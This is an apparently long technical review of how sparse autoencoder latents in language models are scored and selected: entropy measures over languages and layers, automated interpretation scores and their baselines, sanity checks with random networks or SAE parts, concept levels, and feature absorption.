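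As Andrylie and colleagues describe the procedure, the fourth step determines the final result, and there is no cutoff on entropy. This can let in latents that are barely specific to any language. If a latent is active on 18 per cent of tokens in one language and 8 per cent in each of the other 14, no other language reaches the halfway mark, but the entropy is 2.68 out of a possible 2.71. Anyone using the method should therefore check the entropy as well as the assigned language.

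In Llama 3.2 1B, a small multilingual model, the method identified 540 of about two million latents as language-specific. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Descriptions written by a language model were moderately good at predicting where the latents were active, and somewhat better for latents with low entropy.

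Suppressing the latents for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. Activating them could shift the output into the target language, though strong activation also made the text less coherent. As a further check, the researchers identified a text's language by counting how often each language's latents fired. This method performed slightly worse than fastText, an established language classifier.

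This evidence is stronger for the selected group as a whole than for each latent in it. One "Japanese" latent in layer 8, for example, fired strongly on Bulgarian word parts. SAE-LAPE uses the count form of entropy, so it can select a latent that fires most often in one language but most strongly in another. Also computing the weighted form would reveal such cases.

### Script as a confound

Low entropy over languages does not show whether a latent detects a language or its script. Of the 15 languages in the study, only Hindi uses Devanagari, only Thai uses Thai script and only Korean uses Hangul. A latent that detects Devanagari letters would therefore get the same score as one that detects Hindi.

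Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) by rewriting sentences in Latin letters, which leaves the language and the words unchanged. They ran SAE-LAPE on the original and romanised texts and compared the selected latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. It was typically below 0.3, which for two sets of equal size means that fewer than half of the latents in one are also in the other. The romanised sets also shared almost no latents with the English sets, so the model was not simply treating romanised Hindi as English.

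Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the similarity much less than romanisation did. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script, the similarity often exceeded 0.7. Both tests used the same thresholds, so the low figures for romanisation are unlikely to be only an effect of latents falling just above or below a threshold. Several languages in Latin script had lower similarity after shuffling, which suggests that some of their latents depend on sequences of words.

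Romanisation changes the tokens as well as the script, so the low similarity could come from tokenization. Verma and colleagues answer that the similarity stayed low in the middle layers, well past the input. They also found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate romanised text fairly well, so unfamiliarity with romanised text does not explain it. Neither result fully separates the effect of script from that of tokenization, because dividing the text into different tokens could affect every later layer.

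The results do not show that the model lacks more abstract knowledge of languages. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict properties such as a language's family, syntax and sound system. The units selected for both the original and the romanised text were the most informative, so they are better candidates for language latents than the full SAE-LAPE selection.

Verma and colleagues also changed the fourth step, assigning a latent to another language only if the share of that language's tokens on which it was active reached 80 per cent of the maximum. A latent active on 18 per cent of Hindi tokens and 14 per cent of Marathi tokens would be specific to Hindi under this rule but shared under the original one. Because Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, the choice of threshold affects the labels of latents like this one.

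### Layers

An SAE is normally trained on activations from one layer, so the entropy of its latents over layers would always be zero. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, instead trained a single SAE on activations from every layer of a model. For each latent, they computed the share of its activation that came from each layer. The entropy of these shares ranges from 0, for a latent active at only one layer, to the logarithm of the number of layers, for a latent equally active at all of them.

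The researchers used variance as their main measure because entropy ignores the order of the layers. A latent split equally between layers 3 and 4 has the same entropy (ln 2) as one split equally between layers 1 and 12, but their variances are 0.25 and 30.25. The researchers did not use either measure to discard latents.

Layer entropy can also mislead when it is pooled over many tokens. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one. In the Pythia models, the variance in the layer at which a latent was active was only about 1 to 10 per cent as large for a single token as it was overall. High layer entropy therefore does not show that a latent carries the same information from layer to layer, because the latent may be active early in the model for one word and late for another.

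### Scoring latents during training

All of these scores apply to a finished dictionary. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used entropy during training to decide which latents could be active. They started with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. They suspected that latents with rare but very strong activations were crowding out more consistent ones.

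Their design, SampledSAE, scores each latent for the batch and keeps the K × ℓ highest-scoring latents as a candidate pool, where K is the average number of active latents per token. BatchTopK then selects activations only from that pool. At ℓ = 1, the pool has only K latents for the whole batch, while a large enough ℓ restores ordinary BatchTopK. The researchers compared four ways to choose the pool: entropy, two measures of a latent's total strength in the batch, and random choice.

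Here the entropy is over positions in the batch, which reverses some results from token entropy. A latent that fires equally on 50 occurrences of "the" has a token entropy of zero but a batch entropy of ln 50, about 3.91. The paper describes its entropy score as favouring latents that concentrate on particular inputs, which would mean low entropy. But the score in its formula is the entropy itself, and the method keeps the highest-scoring latents, so as written it favours latents whose activity is widely spread. The experiment is therefore not good evidence for or against selecting specialised latents.

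The researchers trained the SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with 25 million tokens. They then measured how well a classifier could recognise given concepts from only five latents:

| Candidate pool | Explained variance | Accuracy with five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ℓ = 3 | 69.2% | 78.7% |
| Total strength (L2 norm), ℓ = 5 | 95.3% | 85.1% |
| Random, ℓ = 4 | 86.2% | 78.0% |
| No pool (BatchTopK) | 97.5% | 80.2% |

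The entropy pool was about as accurate as a random pool but much worse at reconstruction, although the pool sizes differ slightly. Selecting by strength improved accuracy with five latents and reduced feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. With ten latents, however, BatchTopK was more accurate, at 87.6 per cent against 85.6 per cent.

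Every pool also made the latents less repeatable. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match in a run with a different seed was 0.277 for BatchTopK and between 0.157 and 0.179 for the four versions of SampledSAE. On artificial data, where the true concepts are known, SampledSAE reconstructed the inputs so poorly that the researchers postponed their test of how many concepts it recovers.

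### Unequal categories and samples

Each version of entropy can only detect differences between the categories it uses. If Hindi is the only language in the data written in Devanagari, a latent that fires on the script will look specific to Hindi. Adding an equal amount of Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, would raise the latent's entropy to about ln 2 if it fired equally often in both languages. Adding romanised Hindi as a separate category would show whether a supposed Hindi latent still fires when the script changes.

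Label entropy also depends on how finely the categories are divided. ImageNet has 118 classes for dogs but only five for domestic cats. In a large sample, a latent that fires equally on every dog class has a label entropy of 4.77, while one that fires equally on every cat class has 1.61, even though neither concept is broader in any useful sense. Merging the classes into "dog" and "cat" before the calculation would bring both scores to zero.

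Unequal sample sizes also distort the score. If a latent responds equally to two classes, but the sample has 900 images of one and 100 of the other, summed activations give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 instead of 0.69. Dividing each sum by the number of images in that class corrects this. SAE-LAPE makes the equivalent correction by starting from the share of each language's tokens on which the latent activates.

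Entropy over languages can't correct for differences in what the texts are about. Verma and colleagues, who followed the original set-up, report that English, German, French and Spanish had text from all three source datasets, while Italian and Portuguese had text from only one. A latent for a writing style found in just one dataset could then look like a latent for particular languages. Using translations of the same sentences in every language removes most of this problem.

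Imbalance in the SAE's own training data is harder to correct afterwards. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English, which dominates that data, has finer-grained latents, some of which fire too rarely to pass the 10 per cent condition, so the method may miss them. Their language classifier has a related bias. It adds up firings without adjusting for the number of latents per language, so it favours languages for which the method found more latents.

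## Testing whether a latent has a recognisable meaning

Entropy compares only the categories that a researcher supplies. Without these categories, someone has to read examples of a latent's activity and look for a pattern. Researchers now leave most of this reading to language models. One model writes a description of the latent, and a second model, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent is active in text that the first model did not see. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automatic interpretation score.

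### From examples to a score

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues offer eight tests for SAEs, one of which automates this procedure for a sample of 1,000 live latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe the steps in detail:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over a body of text, and cut out windows of 21 tokens.
2. Show a language model 15 windows in which the latent is active: the ten with the strongest activations, and five drawn with probability proportional to activation. Markers show the active tokens. The model returns a short description.
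3. Choose 14 other windows for the test: two with very strong activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. Shuffle them and leave out the markers.
4. Give the judge the description and the 14 windows, and ask which of them activate the latent.
5. Divide the number of correct answers by 14.

A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1 per cent of its maximum activation anywhere in it.

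This is a detection score, because the judge only has to detect whether a window contains an activation. The older method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 for single neurons. The judge predicts the strength of the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Suppose a latent's activations on "a calm and peaceful lake" are 0, 2.0, 0, 2.4 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 8, 0, 8 and 2. The correlation is about 0.97, and the judge's use of a different scale doesn't affect it. Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a capable model, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five scores in 2024 that take less compute.

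Fuzzing is one of the scores that need less compute. The researcher marks some tokens in each example, and the judge uses the latent's description to decide whether the marks are in the right place. Suppose a latent is active on commas in recipes, but its description is "cooking". This description can score well on detection, because windows from recipes do contain activations. Fuzzing can expose the mistake, because a judge using this description may accept a mark on "flour" instead of the comma.

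### What the same answer every time would score

For example, a latent has the description "words for calm", and four of its 14 test windows are active. The judge finds three of them and misses the fourth, a weak activation on "longer". It also wrongly picks one of the ten inactive windows, which mentions a quiet harbour. It is right about 3 + 9 = 12 windows, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86.

A judge that ignored the description and always answered "inactive" would be right about ten windows and score 0.71. The description has gained only two correct answers, which is much less impressive than 0.86 sounds. How much a constant answer earns depends on the mix of examples. The last column below assumes that the judge continues to find 75 per cent of active windows and to reject 90 per cent of inactive ones:

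| Active and inactive windows | Best constant answer | Its score | Expected score of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | "Inactive" | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 50 and 50 | Either | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 12 and 2 | "Active" | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The first row is the mix in SAEBench's documentation, assuming none of the random windows is active. The last row is the mix Gerasimov and colleagues describe for the same benchmark: two windows with top activations, ten drawn in proportion to activation and two drawn at random. With that mix, always answering "active" would beat the average score of 0.82 that they report for an ordinary SAE. They also write that they followed SAEBench's defaults, and Wang and colleagues give the same numbers as the documentation, so Gerasimov and colleagues probably swapped two numbers in their description. For their analysis of the wording of descriptions, they kept those that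 scored above 0.7, which is a weak cutoff because a constant answer could reach it under either mix.

Dense latents make the problem worse. If a latent fires independently on 10 per cent of tokens, about 89 per cent of random 21-token windows contain at least one firing, and always answering "active" would score about 0.92 on the SAEBench mix. Both figures are lower in practice, because real firings cluster and the 1 per cent threshold excludes the weakest firings. Even so, a high detection score on its own is weak evidence that a dense latent has a recognisable meaning.

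One simple correction is to average the judge's accuracy on active windows with its accuracy on inactive windows. This gives (0.75 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.83, in the example, and 0.50 for a judge that always gives the same answer. The other is to use the AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random active window above a random inactive one. The AUC is also 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell active windows from inactive ones, whatever the proportion of each.

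Neither correction removes the noise in a score from 14 windows. For the judge in the example, the standard error is about 0.09, so a latent that scores 0.86 may be no better than one that scores 0.79. Averaging over 1,000 latents nearly eliminates this noise, so 14 windows per latent are enough to compare dictionaries. Choosing between individual latents requires about 130 windows per latent to reduce the standard error to 0.03.

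### How the choice of examples changes the result

A description written from the strongest activations may fit only those. The latent described earlier fires ten times at strength 10 on one token and ninety times at strength 0.1 on ninety others. Its ten strongest examples all show the same token, so the description will name that token and miss 90 per cent of the firings. The test may not reveal this. SAEBench counts a latent as active only when its activation exceeds 1 per cent of its maximum, which is 0.1 here, so all ninety weak firings count as inactive. Gerasimov and colleagues count a window as active if the latent's activation is above zero anywhere in it, so the same firings would count against the description.

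The obvious remedy is to sample across the whole range of activations, which SAEBench partly does with its weighted draws. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives guidelines for writing descriptions that hold in a broader set of contexts. A broader sample usually lowers the score, because weak activations are harder to explain, but the lower score is more useful to someone who plans to treat any activation as a hit.

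The inactive examples matter just as much. Suppose Gao and colleagues' latent for "don't stop" and "can't stop" is described only as "the word 'stop'". Random windows of 21 tokens rarely contain "stop", so the judge will usually get all 14 windows right. If the ten inactive windows all contained "stop" in other phrases, the judge would wrongly pick all ten and score 4/14, or 0.29, for the same latent and description.

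EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes this point about scoring methods in general. These methods reward a description for covering the latent's activations, but random counterexamples are a weak check on whether the description is too broad. The group suggests harder counterexamples from neighbouring latents, which respond to similar text. Another option is to have a language model write new texts from the description and count how many activate the latent. Given "the word 'stop'", the model would write many sentences without "don't" or "can't", and most would not activate the latent. But the model may never write some of the phrases that activate it, so this test can miss them.

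Scores depend on the choice of examples enough to affect published comparisons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the corpus, the draw of examples, the model that writes descriptions and the wording of the prompt. Over five draws of examples, the average simulation score ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, while the average detection score stayed at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made little difference to either. Across all metrics, the four choices together accounted for more variation than the design of the SAE. The study found that detection was the most stable score, fuzzing was unreliable under all conditions, and the ranking of the top latents was also unstable. The unstable ranking matters most for selection, because a shortlist of the 100 "most interpretable" latents may partly reflect which examples were drawn.

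The studies here mostly used judge models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which are weak by current standards. A stronger judge would misread fewer windows, but it could not correct a description that is wrong about contexts the test never includes.

### Finding the intruder

All these scores depend both on whether the latent has a clear pattern and on whether a model could describe it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two with an intruder test, which needs no description. They adapted it from a test of topic models in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong.

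The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. The latent is active in four of them and inactive in the fifth, the intruder, which comes from the examples of other latents. Markers highlight the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so each trial tests one level of strength. Random guessing would identify the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

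Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four SAEs they had trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder in 65 per cent of trials, and in 78 per cent when the activations were strongest. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85), though its scores were usually lower. Paulo and Belrose think this agreement suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 27 per cent, barely above chance, so the results depend on the judge. Judges can also be biased, as in the Boltz-1 protein study, where the judge was biased towards residue identity.

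The human evidence is thin because the two testers had designed the test themselves and saw only 10 to 20 trials for a typical latent. Beating chance at the usual 5 per cent level takes at least five correct answers in ten trials (50 per cent), but only 16 in the 50 trials that Claude had (32 per cent).

Accuracy was up to 20 per cent lower for activations in the lowest tenth of the range than for those in the highest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75 per cent across the whole range. Weak activations are therefore not always noise, and a researcher can use the test to choose a threshold for each latent.

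In a second experiment, the latent was active in all five passages, but the intruder came from a different part of the activation range. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, nobody could find the intruder except by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 per cent of the time when four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest. When the four had weak activations, it did no better than chance, however strong the fifth was. Strong examples seem to share something that weak ones lack, which contradicts the idea that most latents detect a single concept that is either present or absent.

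Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector. If a latent has a clear meaning, the passages that activate it should be closer to one another than to passages that don't. This method is fast, but its results correlated much less with the human results (0.48, against 0.84 for Claude). The embedding reflects the whole passage and gives little weight to the token on which the latent is active.

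The intruder test has the same weakness as detection with random counterexamples. If four passages contain "don't stop" and the fifth is about gardening, a judge can easily pick the intruder without knowing whether the latent also fires on "stop" elsewhere. A latent for the fragment "Tor" would pass as easily as one for the Byzantine Empire. Sun and colleagues' context-binding latents, whose meaning changes from text to text, would probably still fail even though the test doesn't require a description, unless all the passages came from one text.

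### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

A more basic doubt is whether a good score has anything to do with what the language model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by running the whole procedure on networks with random weights. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What is random |
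|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | All weights, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | The same, except for the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Control | The input vectors, drawn afresh each time a token occurs; the other weights are trained |

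An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. In every version except the control, a given token always has the same embedding, even if it is random.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on some or all layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of web text. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the descriptions. The main score was the AUC for fuzzing.

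For Pythia-6.9b, the trained and random versions had overlapping interpretation scores at every layer tested, while the control was near chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The gap in interpretation scores was wider in the smallest models, where random versions did relatively poorly. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that the scores fail in many settings, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests.

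The result seems robust, since it held for SAEs trained on a billion tokens, for dictionaries of several sizes, and for detection as well as fuzzing. The detection check is important because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* raises doubts about fuzzing. The weakest point is that the researchers repeated the runs with five seeds only for the smallest model.

The paper's examples help explain the scores by showing that the model that writes descriptions can make a detector for one token sound like an abstract concept. In one random version, Llama described a latent in layer 12 as responding to adjectives of size and to nouns for things whose size the text describes. In its three strongest examples, the latent was active only on the word "small", and it was inactive on "large" in a text about separate areas for large and small dogs. The description is too broad, but it would do well on random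 counterexamples because few of them mention size. Another latent was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Token entropy did separate the versions. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, it was generally lower, and latents did not become more complex with depth. Trained models also had latents with both high entropy and a high score, but random versions did not. In random versions, latents spread over more tokens usually had worse descriptions.

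Heap and colleagues caution that entropy does not measure abstractness directly, so it is more useful when combined with the accuracy of a latent's description. A latent that is active on many different tokens and still has an accurate description is less likely to be something that a random network would produce. Choosing latents this way would also exclude real single-word detectors in trained models, so it suits a search for abstract concepts better than a search for everything the model represents.

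### Why random networks have something to describe

One reply to this experiment is that the descriptions of latents in random networks may be perfectly true. Text has structure before any model processes it. Each word is rare, and so are most topics, so a list of the words and topics present at any point is sparse. Heap and colleagues show with a short argument that random weights can preserve this. Let the input be

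x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the directions that represent them. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Wx is also a sum of a few directions, now columns of WD, with the same z. An SAE trained on Wx can find these directions as it could the columns of D, provided that W keeps them distinct. The latent for "small" in a random network therefore correctly identifies a feature of the text, which the network has only passed on.

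Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. The output looked sparse even when the input was plain Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more. In their control, the network was intact but the tokens had no consistent vectors, and the descriptions failed. This suggests that the added structure does not produce the good descriptions.

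Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports the same interpretation. Using SAEs, it found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork depends on the relation between several pieces, so a network has to compute it, whereas many meaningful units in text are single rare words, which a random network passes on unchanged.

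A high interpretation score is good evidence that a latent has a pattern someone can state, but poor evidence that the model learned that pattern in training. Someone using latents to sort documents can use a correct detector for "small" wherever it came from, but someone studying how a model reasons needs to rule out that a random network would have produced the same latent.

### SAEs with random parts

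Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the experiment round. They kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They designed three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
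- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores reflected what an SAE learns, a fully trained one should clearly beat all three. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. To test interpretability, they sampled 200 live latents from each SAE with 160 active latents per token. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then judged 50 active and 50 inactive sequences per latent. Giving the same answer for every sequence would score 0.50.

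The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on average and its soft-frozen version 0.88. The frozen encoder scored much lower, though about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the baselines had quite abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", but the researchers chose these examples from the highest-scoring latents.

They compared the same SAEs on three other measures. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a given concept, where 0.50 is chance. The editing score is high if swapping latents changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

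| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. The interpretation scores come from a single run, which is not enough to tell whether the gap of 0.02 is real.

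The closest match, the soft-frozen decoder, is also less random than its name suggests. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f has length one and satisfies the constraint. Yet its cosine similarity to f is 0.6, far higher than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent, but a latent can represent much of a concept without pointing directly at it. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still permits a similarity of about 0.31 to f. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

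The soft-frozen SAE should also score well on interpretation because a description predicts when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and its encoder was free to learn. The judge never sees the decoder direction. The experiment therefore shows that an interpretation score gives almost no information about whether the decoder direction is meaningful, which matters to anyone who plans to steer a model with it. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for the score itself, and the fully trained SAE clearly outscored it.

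Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions, so the researchers attribute its success on the artificial data to the simplicity of that data.

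They advise training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each measure. The same approach works for choosing individual latents. On a balanced test, nearly a third of frozen-encoder latents, whose encoder rows are random, would pass a cutoff of 0.7, so that cutoff is less strict than it sounds. Scoring a few hundred of these latents with the same examples and judge shows how high the cutoff must be for most of them to fail.

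## The levels of concept that latents capture, from subwords to abstract ideas

A latent for the letters "st" and a latent for etiquette can have the same interpretation score, because the score measures only how well a description fits. Someone choosing latents therefore also needs to know what level of concept each one captures. Latents for word fragments also tend to be less stable than latents for phrases, recurring less often across seeds.

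### Published examples

Punctuation and formatting are the lowest level. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent that a language model described as "Sentence endings or periods". Letters and word fragments come next. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a latent for the letters "st", which is active on "stasis", "isStatic" and "RestController".

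A latent for a single word usually covers its variants. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a latent for "short" that is also active on "SHORT". Latents can also cover synonyms across languages, and Zhang and colleagues list latents active on "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Other latents capture phrases and grammatical constructions. Bhalla and colleagues cite one described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences", which combines a word with a position in the sentence.

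Topic latents respond to what a passage is about. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which each layer divides its computation among 128 small networks called experts. In layer 30, one expert mainly drove latents about Java and Android, and another drove latents about front-end web code. Bhalla and colleagues found an even more abstract latent, described as "etiquette and social behavior guidelines", in data about harmful requests.

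Some latents are better described by the token they promote than by the text that activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a latent in layer 22 of Gemma 2 that promotes "hair", although none of the tokens that activated it most strongly was a form of that word. Turning it up made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. By contrast, a latent in layer 8 was active on "primary", but turning it up had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school".

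Latents for specific concepts can also nest within latents for broader ones. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest other latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the same tokens. When the broader latent was active on under 1 per cent of all tokens, 70 per cent of the pairs they tested were a true subcategory and category, such as Reuters and CNN within news media. The share was only 3 per cent when the broader latent was active on over 10 per cent of tokens. Most nested latents lie within one of these very broad latents, so nesting alone is poor evidence of a conceptual hierarchy.

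### How to assign a level

To assign a level to a latent, a researcher starts with the list of tokens on which it is active, including those where it is only weakly active. If the list is varied, the researcher then checks whether the tokens share a spelling, a grammatical role or a meaning. This can be done by rewording the text without changing its meaning, and then changing the meaning while keeping the wording.

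Suppose a latent is active on "grief" in "Her grief lasted for years". Four explanations predict different results:

| New text | Fragment "gr" | Word "grief" | Words for grief | Topic of bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her grudge lasted for years" | Active | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "Her sorrow lasted for years" | Silent | Silent | Active | Active |
| "She wept for years after the funeral" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Active |
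| "Good grief, that bus was late" | Active | Active | Active only if it ignores the sense | Silent |

The paraphrase in the third row has no word that corresponds to "grief", so the researcher has to check whether the latent activates anywhere in the sentence. Translation is a stricter test than a synonym, but a failure is harder to interpret. A latent that doesn't activate on the German "Trauer" may respond to the English word itself, or to its meaning but only in English.

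Replacing "small" with "large" would likewise have exposed the over-broad description of the "small" latent in Heap and colleagues' random network.

If a latent captures word fragments or whole words, researchers can test its description on the entire vocabulary, where it can score much lower than on a sample. For example, a language model wrote a rule for one of Zhang and colleagues' latents, which is associated with the letter B. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was 0.55, because the balanced sample of held-out tokens contained too few of those that the rule wrongly accepted.

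To identify latents that promote a next token, Arad and colleagues multiply each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix. This gives every vocabulary token a score, and they take the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much turning the latent up raises the probability of the listed tokens after a neutral prompt. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, while the "hair" latent has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81.

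### Feature absorption

A latent can pass all these tests and still have gaps. In a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, but it is silent on "short". Latent 1085, which is specific to the word "short", is active instead. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption and traced it in three steps:

1. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the first letter of a token from the model's activations. It recognised that "short" starts with S, so the information was there.
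2. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off each active latent in turn. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the score for the correct letter.
3. They removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on the tokens that activate it, so it contributes a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

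Training for sparsity encourages an SAE to merge a general feature into a more specific latent. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + w, where s means "starts with S", w is the rest of the word's meaning, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with separate latents for s and w must activate both at 1. If the second latent instead points along (s + w)/√2, the SAE needs only that latent, with an activation of √2. Both SAEs reconstruct "short" exactly, but the second reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one. In a TopK SAE, this leaves room for another latent to be active. The general S latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include s twice.

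Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one direction occurred only together with another, one latent combined the two directions, and the other failed to fire when both were present. Absorption can therefore occur even when the data fully meet the simplifying assumptions behind SAEs and the dictionary is the right size.

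To measure absorption in real models, they took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. A token counted as absorbed if one other latent had clearly the largest effect on the spelling and its decoder direction was slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and every SAE they tested had some absorption. Absorption differs from feature splitting, where, for example, one latent covers words that start with "l" and another covers words that start with "L", so the pair still covers the whole concept.

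The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out tokens where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a fractional version that counts partial cases and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

### What later work on letters adds

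Zhang and colleagues repeated the letter task on 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their results cast doubt on whether the general latent means "starts with S". For each letter, they took the latent with the fewest active tokens among those covering at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Only 5 per cent of these latents closely matched the letter. In the most common case, the latent covered nearly all the right tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A better description is "the letter near the start", though that also fits only roughly.

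The absorbing latents were not simply narrower versions of the letter latent, because across all the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent started with some other letter. In one TopK SAE, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and the "st" latent absorbed 306 of them, but only 56 per cent of the tokens that activated the "st" latent started with S. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, in which the SAE uses the more specific one.

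How much absorption occurs depends heavily on k, the number of active latents per token. These are the results for TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, where a "narrow" latent is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| k | How often the letter latent is active when a narrow latent is | Share of the letter's tokens with only a narrow latent active | Letters for which the letter latent covers at least half the tokens |
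|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 8.9 |

Raising k from 40 to 160 nearly removes the gaps. At 640, the letter latent is no longer specific to one letter.

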